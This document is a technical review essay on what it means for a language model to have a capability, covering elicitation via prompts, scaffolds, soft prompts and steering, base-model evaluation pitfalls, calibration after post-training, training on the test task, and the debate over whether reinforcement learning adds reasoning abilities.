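They use "tries" to mean only that the output is best explained as being directed at the task. This does not require the model to have a wish or an intention.

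One way to test whether a model's output is an attempt at a task is to change the input. If a model is adding 23 + 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus". A model instructed to output 57 fails this test because it also answers 57 to 24 + 34. A model that picks a random number fails because its answer will probably change when the question is reworded. A model that answers 58 to 23 + 34, 59 to 24 + 34, and 58 again when only the wording changes is trying to add but getting the sum wrong.

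To apply this test, a researcher runs many questions under several sets of background conditions and discards every output that doesn't meet a criterion, chosen in advance, for whether the model was trying. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test does not suit every task. For example, almost any change to a sentence changes its correct translation, so a researcher testing translation can make few changes that keep the correct answer the same. Also, when two explanations predict the same outputs in every case, behaviour can't show which is right, and researchers may have to look inside the network.

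The distinction between trying and succeeding helps explain several familiar effects. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples in a prompt get a model to attempt the task, whereas chain-of-thought prompting makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Preference training against hate speech mostly reduces attempts and leaves the underlying ability intact. Harding and Sharadin also imagine a perfect content filter, which removes the ability from the product but not from the model inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a tennis player without a racket keeps her general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to do it now.

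But the definition has a gap when a model never tries. UNIFORM's answers change whether or not the question does, so practically all of them fail the test for counting as attempts. In ordinary logic, "if it tries, it succeeds" is true of something that never tries, so by this definition UNIFORM could add, translate and do everything else. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on results when few attempts remain, but that is advice about evidence, and the definition itself would still need a minimum number of attempts.

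Saying that a model can do something could instead mean that it *would* do it if it tried. Philosophers usually understand ability this way, but there is an old objection. Keith Lehrer imagined having a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose to, so he seems unable to take one. Harding and Sharadin recognise the same problem in a hypothetical model whose training makes it refuse to produce hate speech whatever the prompt. The model seems to have lost the ability, even though it might still succeed if it tried.

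As a fallback, they use a proposal from Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, on which someone can do A if some action is practically available to them such that, if they tried it, they would do A. For an LLM, they suggest measuring availability by how probable the model makes the relevant outputs. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that Mandelkern and colleagues' original proposal doesn't escape Lehrer's objection. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, find that some of the old problems also return when philosophers replace the conditional with a disposition to act when trying. The LLM version has a further difficulty. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives every token a nonzero probability, so someone has to decide how probable an output must be, or how many attempts to allow, before the action counts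 as available.

### A scaffold that contains the answers

If background conditions can include anything, they can include the answers, as they do when a strategy puts the correct sum into the prompt. A scaffold might look up the product of two 20-digit numbers in a table, or calculate it with Python, and then write the result into the input with a request to repeat it. Any network that can copy forty digits would then succeed under some background condition. Philosophers might call this a wide ability, one that depends on a system's surroundings as well as its internal make-up. Narrow abilities depend only on internal make-up, so two copies of the same weights share all of them, even if only one copy has access to Python.

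Harding and Sharadin think the requirement to try excludes conditions rigged so that a scaffold supplies the product and the network only has to copy it. Whether it does depends on which changes the tester makes. If the tester changes a digit in one of the factors, the scaffold supplies a new product and the network's answer changes. If the tester only rewords the question, the answer stays the same. A network that merely copies therefore passes both tests. It fails only if the tester replaces the supplied product with a wrong one, which should not affect the answer of a network that is really multiplying.

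Harding and Sharadin also limit the tester to changes that could occur where people will use the model, and a working scaffold never supplies a wrong product. So they would probably grant the network a "deployment-specific" ability to multiply, as they do for a model that has memorised every question it will be asked, but they would still deny it the general ability.

The wrong product isn't a perfect test either, because a network that can multiply might still trust a tool over its own calculation. Comparing several levels of help tells the tester more. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which is about models that take images as well as text, defines capability relative to the help supplied:

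$$\text{Cap}(X_i;a) = P(X_i=1 \mid do(\mathbf{A}=a)).$$

Here $X_i=1$ means success on the task, and $a$ records whether the tester supplies correct results for the earlier steps, false ones, or none. The "do" means the tester sets $a$ deliberately. For the 20-digit multiplication, the earlier steps could be the partial products. A network that can only add up rows would do well with correct partial products and badly without them. The paper calls success with correct earlier steps "intrinsic capability", although many readers would expect the term to mean success without help.

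Harding and Sharadin also offer a defence they call the fixed point perspective. A feature of the scaffold belongs to the model to the extent that it stays the same in all evaluations of that model. They add that very complex scaffolding, such as software that chains many LLM calls together, should count as a change to the architecture and so create a new model. The new model could then multiply numbers without the old network having gained that ability.

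This doesn't deal with the answer table, because being complex and being fixed are different properties. Researchers can change a complex scaffold between tests, and a table of 100 products is very simple software. The rule also makes a model's boundaries depend on what testers happen to do. If everyone uses a company's model through the same filters, the filters are part of the model. If the weights leak and one laboratory runs them without the filters, the filters become background conditions, and the model can do things it couldn't do before, although its weights haven't changed. Harding and Sharadin could accept this, since they consider the boundary conventional, but then the rule gives no independent reason to exclude the table.

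Another option is to measure how much the scaffold adds. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, use the length of the shortest program that, given a model's weights $\theta$, reaches a score of at least $\delta$ on task $T$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

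Prompts, training data and adapters all count towards the length. A table of answers for a fixed test of 100 products of 20-digit numbers is short. Each answer has about forty digits at 3.3 bits per digit, so the table takes up 1.7 kilobytes. A table for all pairs of 20-digit numbers would need nearly $10^{40}$ entries.

The difference $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ measures the model's contribution as how much shorter the program becomes when it has the weights. For multiplication the difference is close to zero, because one line of Python does the job without a model. A network that copies Python's answer therefore gets almost no credit, which seems right, but a network that did the multiplication itself would also get almost none. The difference measures how much information the model saves somebody who needs to do the task, not whether the model can do it.

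### Soft prompts and adapters

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its weights, so they hold that fine-tuning creates a new model, while prompting reveals what the existing one can do. They see no other principled view of fine-tuning, since it differs only in degree from training a new model that starts from the old one's weights. On this view, adding a small adapter creates a new model but adding a soft prompt does not, although the two methods are otherwise very similar.

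A language model normally looks up a vector for each input token. A soft prompt is a short series of extra vectors placed before these, which need not correspond to any tokens. Training adjusts the extra vectors to improve performance while the model's weights stay fixed. A LoRA adapter adds small trainable matrices to the model's own, usually totaling less than one percent of its parameters.

A soft prompt and a set of LoRA adapters can be the same size. In Llama 3.1 8B, which uses internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, a soft prompt of 20 vectors contains 81,920 numbers. The smallest LoRA adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains 8,192, so adapters for ten such matrices also contain 81,920. A team could train both on the same thousand multiplication problems and perhaps get much the same behaviour. By Harding and Sharadin's criterion, success with the soft prompt would show that the original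 model could multiply, but success with the adapters would show this only of a new model.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues would count the two as about the same size. At 16 bits per number, each takes up 164 kilobytes, slightly more than the 151 kilobytes they found enough to adapt open models to strong performance on some tasks. In principle, 164 kilobytes could also store nearly 10,000 forty-digit answers. A soft prompt can therefore also bring in outside information, so leaving the weights unchanged does not guarantee that the model already had the ability.

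Harding and Sharadin soften the contrast in a footnote, where they accept that success after a small amount of fine-tuning is indirect evidence about the original model, which probably had the ability already. By their own definition, the unchanged weights must then succeed under some background condition, even if nobody has found it. The view is consistent, and researchers can test its prediction that some prompt should usually work where a small adapter does.

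Their core function takes tokens, so strictly it doesn't accept soft prompts. They could let it begin after the embedding lookup, but engineers can also intervene deeper in the network. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) leave the weights fixed and steer the model by adding a vector to its internal states at every layer while it runs. In one experiment, they derived the vector from the difference between a 4-billion-parameter base model and its post-trained version, then converted it to fit the larger base model Qwen3-14B. The larger model's accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 61.1 to 71.3 percent, above the 67.8 percent of its post-trained version.

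The simplest form of steering adds the same vector at the same place every time. This is mathematically equivalent to adding a bias term to the network, and biases are weights. (The equivalence isn't exact for Balasubramanian and colleagues' method, which also rescales the states.) An engineer could therefore store the same modification as a steering file or as new weights, but only storing it as new weights would clearly make a new model.

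### What "latent capability" means

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that steering brings out latent capabilities. The phrase "latent capabilities" is ambiguous, as a distinction Aristotle drew about knowledge in *De Anima* shows. A child who has never heard Greek can speak it in the sense that she could learn it. Someone who knows Greek but is asleep can speak it in a stronger sense. Someone who is speaking Greek is exercising the ability.

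If "latent" means that a model could learn a task, even a network with random weights has a vast number of latent capabilities. People who say that a base model has a latent capability usually mean that it already has the ability, much as a Greek speaker can still speak Greek while asleep, and that post-training or a good prompt brings it out. Learning a task quickly doesn't prove that the ability was already there. A Dutch speaker will probably learn German faster than a Japanese speaker does, without having known German beforehand. Some cases fall in between, such as someone who spoke Greek as a child and needs a week of practice to get it back.

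Balasubramanian and colleagues count a capability as present when the model's average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, is well above a baseline and stays so when the wording changes slightly. They call it latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Harding and Sharadin look for the best conditions, whereas this definition of presence uses an average, so the result depends on which prompts are chosen. The base model Qwen1.5-7B, for example, scored 8.0 percent on the MATH benchmark when the prompt asked only for the answer and 17.9 percent when it asked for step-by-step reasoning.

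The line between latent and absent capabilities falls where training begins, so it has the same problem with soft prompts and adapters. In the maths experiment, the steering vector also came from training, but of a different network. The ability may have been dormant in the larger model, or the vector may have carried some of it over. Another of the team's experiments gives the first explanation some support. A vector for step-by-step reasoning from a larger model raised gemma-2-2B's scores by an average of only 1.6 points, so the vector's effect evidently depends on something in the receiving model. The team calls its definitions incomplete and suggests that a better one would depend on how well researchers can isolate a capability inside the network.

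Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how long a program it takes to get strong performance from a model, rather than drawing a line between latent and absent capabilities. They compared random, pretrained and post-trained versions of two small open models. Strong performance first became reachable with the pretrained weights, but getting all of it typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. With the post-trained weights, far shorter programs were enough. A model that needs a gigabyte of adaptation is closer to learning the task, and one that needs only a short prompt is closer to already knowing it, but no particular length separates the two. Nobody can calculate the true minimum length, so researchers know only the shortest program they have found, and a model that seems to need a gigabyte might need just one sentence that nobody has thought of.

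Psychometricians use "latent" in yet another way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a capability as a latent property of a system that explains and predicts its success across tasks, where "latent" means only that nobody can observe the property directly. In a common version of this approach, a system with capability level $c$ solves a problem of difficulty $d$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c-d)}},$$

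so it solves half of the problems whose difficulty matches its level. In this sense, a Greek speaker's command of the language is latent even while she is talking. The paper also separates capabilities from propensities, which are systematic tendencies such as flattering the user. Harding and Sharadin's suggestion that testers report how often a model tries to do something would be a measure of propensity.

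### Fair comparisons between models

If a capability is what a model can do under its best conditions, comparing two models on the same prompt is unfair. The bare text "23 + 34 =" suits a base model, while a chat model may do better with a question. Harding and Sharadin criticise HELM, a large evaluation project from Stanford, for deliberately using the same prompts with every model. The HELM team knew that tailored prompts would give better results but regarded prompts as part of how users behave. Harding and Sharadin reply that what users can do with a model is a separate question from what the model can do. They recommend finding the conditions under which each model does best, provided it is really attempting the task.

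Searching for the best prompt for each model removes one kind of unfairness but introduces another, because the search takes work. A company that spends a month on prompts for its own model and an hour on a competitor's will probably make its own look better. The best score from many prompts is also partly luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50 percent with each of 20 prompts. On a test of 100 questions, its scores will typically vary by about five points either way, and if they vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 59. Testers can avoid this inflation by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. They can also give each model the same search budget.

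Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model lacks a capability only if no background conditions would let it succeed, and a tester can try only a few. One reliable success can therefore establish a capability, but a failed search shows at most that nobody has yet found the right conditions. This is a serious weakness when the capability is dangerous.

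## How base models behave and how they are tested

Suppose a tester gives a base model and its post-trained version the same exam question, followed by "Answer:". The post-trained version will normally try to answer, but the base model only continues the text, as a textbook might, and the continuation may be a wrong answer with an explanation of the mistake. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) gives an example that begins "C. The answer is incorrect because...". A grading program that reads only the letter would record C as the model's answer, although in Harding and Sharadin's sense the model wasn't trying to answer.

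A correct continuation can be misleading too. Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and 7,600 more in which the second sentence was "Sam made dinner." "Sam made dinner" follows from the first kind of prompt. "Ann had lunch" doesn't follow from the second, but most of the models wrote it on most of these prompts. They apparently picked the name that had occurred only once and copied what came after it. Gemma 3 1B seemed to avoid the fallacy, but when the researchers read its outputs, they found other irrelevant or invalid conclusions. The results fit their view that the valid conclusions were by-products of a word pattern. They didn't test post-trained models on the same prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that only base models behave like this.

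Testers usually try to get a base model to answer with a few-shot prompt, which puts several solved questions before the real one. After five questions that each end in "Answer:" and the right letter, the most likely continuation of the sixth is another letter. Chan and colleagues doubt that a few-shot prompt is enough, because the model may copy only the format of the examples, or how often each letter was correct in them. A post-trained model may need no examples, so the same prompt can help a base model a lot and a post-trained model hardly at all.

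### Scoring letters and scoring text

Even with a few-shot prompt, a base model may keep writing after it has answered. Many testers therefore compare the probabilities it gives to the answer options instead of having it write an answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) presents this as reasonable for models like GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their free text was hard to interpret. The method can go wrong with post-trained models.

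This table shows invented probabilities for the question "Which planet has the shortest year?" with the options A. Venus, B. Mercury, C. Mars and D. Jupiter.

| Next token after "Answer:" | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| B (correct) | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| The | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Anything else | 0.08 | 0.07 |

If the tester compares only the probabilities of the letters, the base model gets the question right and the chat model gets it wrong, because the chat model gives A slightly more probability than B. But the four letters together have only 13 percent of the chat model's probability. If the tester lets both models write, the chat model writes "The planet with the shortest year is Mercury, so the answer is B." The base model writes B, then makes up another question, about the largest planet, and answers it with D. A grading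 program that takes the last letter in the text marks the chat model right and the base model wrong. A program that reads only the first line would mark the base model right.

*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent the answers that post-trained models go on to write. The probabilities also depended more on the prompt's format and favoured particular options more strongly than the written answers did. In *Look at the Text*, models generally scored better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when the researchers graded the written answers instead of the first-token probabilities.

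In cloze scoring, the tester leaves out the lettered list of options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each full answer, such as "Mercury" or "Venus", after the question. The choice between cloze scoring and multiple choice can determine whether a base model seems to know something. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed a set of facts through a model's pretraining. The model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 steps, at multiple choice after 99,000, and at judging whether a statement was true only in a late stage of pretraining. Testing only with multiple choice at 80,000 steps would have missed facts that the model could already supply.

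### What else post-training changes

Post-training also teaches a model to refuse some requests. A grader who reads the text will see the refusal and usually count it as a failure, but a tester who compares the probabilities of the answer letters will miss it, because one letter always ranks highest. *My Answer is C* warns that letter scoring is especially unreliable on sensitive questions for this reason.

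Post-training may also make outputs less varied, although there is less evidence for this. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning from human feedback can "collapse" a model's output distribution, so that most of the probability goes to a few outputs. It also measures how much of the variation in Llama 2's answers comes from rewording the question. This share was larger for the chat version than for the base version, which the paper interprets as a sign that the chat model is more sensitive to wording. However, the share would also rise if the chat model gave less varied answers to each individual wording. Less variety would make repeated attempts less useful, because more of them would be the same.

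Researchers have measured the effect on calibration more thoroughly. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. The usual measure sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert,$$

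where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. ECE stands for expected calibration error.

The best-known result is from 2023, when OpenAI reported that post-training had made GPT-4 less well calibrated than its base model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites this result, and newer measurements on open models agree with it. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), the base version of Gemma 3 27B answered 49.4 percent of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, correctly, with a calibration error of 0.04. The post-trained version answered 47.8 percent correctly, with an error of 0.48. If it was overconfident throughout, its confidence averaged about 96 percent, even though more than half of its answers were wrong. Calibration was much worse after post-training in all seven pairs of models compared.

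*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a smaller effect in six other pairs. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and the calibration error by 13.1. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, increased the error by another 2.7 points.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are well calibrated when they answer immediately but underconfident when they write out their reasoning first. A tester who compares a base model's immediate answers with a chat model's reasoned ones therefore changes both the type of model and whether it reasons before answering.

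### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Many of these changes affect how a model responds, and post-training may change little else. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (here meaning post-training) teaches it which formats to use with users. If this is right, a few examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. The LIMA team fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 varied prompts, with answers in a consistent, helpful style, and it became a capable assistant.

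*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) went further by leaving the weights unchanged. Its method, URIAL, uses a prompt with a few sample exchanges, much like the hidden prefix that Shanahan described. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B got an average rating of 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own post-trained version. The model even seemed to have lost some knowledge in post-training, since the post-trained version produced the false claim that Facebook had never changed its name.

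Such ratings can reward style over correctness. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On GSM8K, a test of such problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7 percent right and the maths copy 46.5 percent. But GPT-4o, given LIMA's own judging prompt, preferred the LIMA copy's answers on 84.4 percent of the questions and the maths copy's on 0.24 percent.

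They also sorted the models' mistakes by type. After training on 100 maths examples, the model had mostly stopped making formatting errors, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to 7,500 examples, and the team concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. I think this conclusion goes further than the error counts support, because they don't show whether the extra examples taught the model to reason or made it use an existing ability more reliably.

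Vergara-Browne and colleagues defend a revised version of the hypothesis. It requires only that a short program can get high performance out of a pretrained model on many complex tasks, not that performance levels off after a few examples. The base models in their study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought OLMo 3 32B to 72.2 percent. But they don't fix how short the program or how high the score must be, so their version claims less than LIMA's "almost entirely". Their results are also consistent with post-training adding something. The best score they could get from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4 percent with the pretrained weights and 82.8 percent with the post-trained ones. Some of that gain may come from GSM8K's training problems, which were in the post-training data.

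*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and chat models lies in stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial. A separate dispute is whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that its base model could not solve even with many attempts.

### Training on the test task

Base models also differ in how well pretraining has prepared them for a test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test when training a model, such as adding question-and-answer data to the pretraining text. The model need not see any of the test's questions, so this differs from leaked test data, and the paper doesn't regard it as cheating.

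They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and compared those from before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices. To allow for differences in computation, they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to rise above the chance level $r$, and $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is then the newer models' average lead at equal computation. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

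The researchers then gave every model the same extra training: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before MMLU, or about 600,000 maths examples before GSM8K. Afterwards, $\theta$ was small and no longer statistically significant. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking (at most 16) and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking (at most 21). Those with more pretraining computation still did better. The extra training gave every model enough practice that earlier practice, though not erased, made little difference.

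Much of the newer models' lead on MMLU depended on the multiple-choice format and disappeared when the team used cloze scoring. On ARC and HellaSwag, two tests that normally use cloze scoring, newer models had no significant lead until the team rewrote the questions as multiple choice. The newer models were evidently better at picking a letter, but there was little sign that they had more knowledge. Being better at picking a letter is still an advantage for somebody who wants to use the model without further training.

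*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 base and post-trained models on 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model on each benchmark's training set. The average agreement between benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, as measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 88 percent of the time, up from 76 percent.

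Equal training is harder to arrange for reasoning tests, because the result depends on the training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports that one small model's score on a maths test varied by over 16 points with the choice of fine-tuning dataset. Wang and Heckel instead applied reinforcement learning to one solved example and then to the test questions, rewarding the majority answer without using the correct one. Before this training, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led their base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the gap nearly vanished, although a version trained on outputs from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.

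Wang and Heckel infer that the base model already had largely similar reasoning abilities. But their procedure changes the weights, so they measured the base model after a small amount of post-training. The result shows that the longer training recipes added little beyond this shorter one, without showing what the original weights could do with the right prompt.

### What counts as a base model now

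These comparisons depend on researchers being able to tell where pretraining ends. Many developers now add mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses smaller amounts of selected data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and that the data often include instruction-formatted text. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that instruction data are increasingly common and describes the use of reasoning data as a trend.

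Chan and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining includes some instruction data, but argue that pretraining text also contains wrong answers, whereas developers select post-training data for success. They distinguish instruction tuning by three features: the data are pairs of instructions and responses, a chat template marks the two parts, and only the response counts towards the loss. Recent mid-training has these features too. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes instruction-following data in the pretraining mixture, then uses about 100 billion tokens of instruction and response pairs in mid-training, with the loss applied only to the responses. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes mid-training on public post-training and reasoning datasets, which a fixed template turns into conversations with marked reasoning. After either stage, a model has already been trained extensively to answer, before any official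 post-training.

Comparisons between models labelled "base" can also hide differences in how they were trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares Steerling-8B, after 150 billion tokens of mid-training, with open base models. Steerling-8B's developers had tried four data mixtures and chosen the only one that improved every benchmark. This is a form of what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task.

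In most of their experiments, Vergara-Browne and colleagues reduced the problem by using the last checkpoint of the first pretraining stage. They could do so because the developers of SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 publish their training data and code as well as the weights. Among larger companies, Meta, Google and Alibaba have released base versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their leading models only after post-training, as Google does with Gemini, so outsiders can't run these tests on their base models.

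## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Researchers can apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to an open base model and test the model before and after training. The trained version usually solves more problems on the first attempt. It may have learned to solve problems that the base model could not, or it may only be more consistent on problems that the base model sometimes solved. To distinguish these explanations, researchers give both models many attempts at each problem.

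### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Testers don't know $p$, so they collect $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

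The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts, drawn from the $n$, that contain no correct attempt. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 64 attempts. Then pass@1 is 2/64, or 0.031, and

$$\text{pass@}8 = 1 - \frac{\binom{62}{8}}{\binom{64}{8}} = 1 - \frac{56 \times 55}{64 \times 63} \approx 0.236.$$

Putting 2/64 straight into $1-(1-p)^k$ would give 0.224. On average that shortcut comes out too low, which is why testers prefer the longer formula.

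A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. When $k$ equals $n$, each problem counts as 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so luck matters a lot for problems that a model rarely solves. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time fails all 64 attempts in about 53 percent of tests.

### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that RLVR only brings out what a base model can already do. For mathematics, the team compared four models (Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts per problem on six benchmarks, which ranged from school problems to AIME, a difficult American competition. The team ran similar comparisons on programming and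 on problems with images, but the starting models there had already had some post-training.

The trained models led at small $k$, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as $k$ grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but missed four that the starting model had solved.

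The team also followed one training run on competition problems and tested the model on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

A hypothetical benchmark of two problems shows how the pass@k curves can cross. The base model solves the first problem in 10 percent of attempts and the second in 2 percent. Training raises the first rate to 90 percent and lowers the second to 0.1 percent. Average pass@1 then rises from 6 to 45 percent, but average pass@128 falls from 96 to 56 percent, because the trained model almost never solves the second problem. In real models, part of the decline comes from less varied answers. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below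 the base model's.

They also checked, on only two problems, how much probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, and concluded that the base model could easily have written them.

Distillation, in which a model is fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can introduce new ways of reasoning, whereas current RLVR keeps a model within the limits of what its base model can do. But DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning from a much larger base model. The reasoning patterns it passed on were new to the small model, and the experiment can't show whether they were also new to DeepSeek-R1 when it went through RLVR.

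Their own tables are less uniform than their conclusion. In a comparison of six RLVR algorithms, all the trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at $k=256$, with 96.4 to 97.4 percent against 96.2. That is a difference of one to six problems out of 500, on a test where the base model had little room to improve. The results support the view that RLVR added little there, but not the stronger claim that base models always score higher when $k$ is large.

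### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Somebody who guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right one with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 0.64.$$

A pass@1024 score on AIME could be largely luck, which would favour whichever model gives more varied answers. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems and gave at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of its 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could occasionally guess without any reasoning. Of the hard problems that remained, the base model had valid chains for 5 of 6 (leaving out one unclear case) and the trained model for 4 of 6. Luck is also an unlikely explanation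 for the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

Judging a chain of reasoning isn't straightforward, though. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct is to a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the listed objects. After several false starts, the model finds the right equation. It then adds the four ownership figures to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so it arrives at the correct answer, 73. A reader might accept this solution for its method, though it would fail a line-by-line check.

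Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR improves correct reasoning, and that the improvement shows when the test grades the chain of thought as well as the final answer. A base model gets no credit for lucky guesses on such a test. Whether the curves still cross depends on how strict the grader is, and Yue and colleagues read too few solutions by hand to settle this.

### Similar gains by other means

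If RLVR mainly makes good answers more frequent, a similar improvement should be possible without it. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) change how they sample from a base model but leave its weights unchanged. The model normally writes a response $y$ with probability $p(y)$. Their method aims to draw responses in proportion to $p(y)^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1. At $\alpha = 4$, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. A low temperature has a similar effect on each token separately, but it doesn't take into account whether a token leads to a good or a bad continuation. Karan and Du's method works with whole responses. It repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft and decides at random, with odds set by the model's own probabilities, whether to keep each change. They report single-attempt accuracy close to that of reinforcement learning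 on mathematics, without the loss of variety over many attempts. The method needs much more computation for each answer.

*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, reports that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when rewards were random and had nothing to do with whether the answer was right. Such rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have strengthened something already in the models. The effect was much weaker or absent in other model families, which suggests that it depends on Qwen's pretraining. This is a reason for caution about the whole debate, because most of its experiments use Qwen models.

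In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how reinforcement learning changes a model's internal states. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses each state as a short list of active features. They trained it on states pooled from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and its checkpoints during reinforcement learning, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. Only about ten features changed much. Those that grew stronger were mostly active on arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps, while features for the people, objects and units in a problem became weaker.

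The researchers then added the strengthened features to the starting model without training it. Its accuracy rose from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, about the same as the trained version's 17.5 percent. But answers counted as correct only if they were in the required format. When the researchers ignored the format, neither the added features nor the short training run changed accuracy much. So most of the apparent improvement came from the model presenting its answers in a form that the grading program could find.

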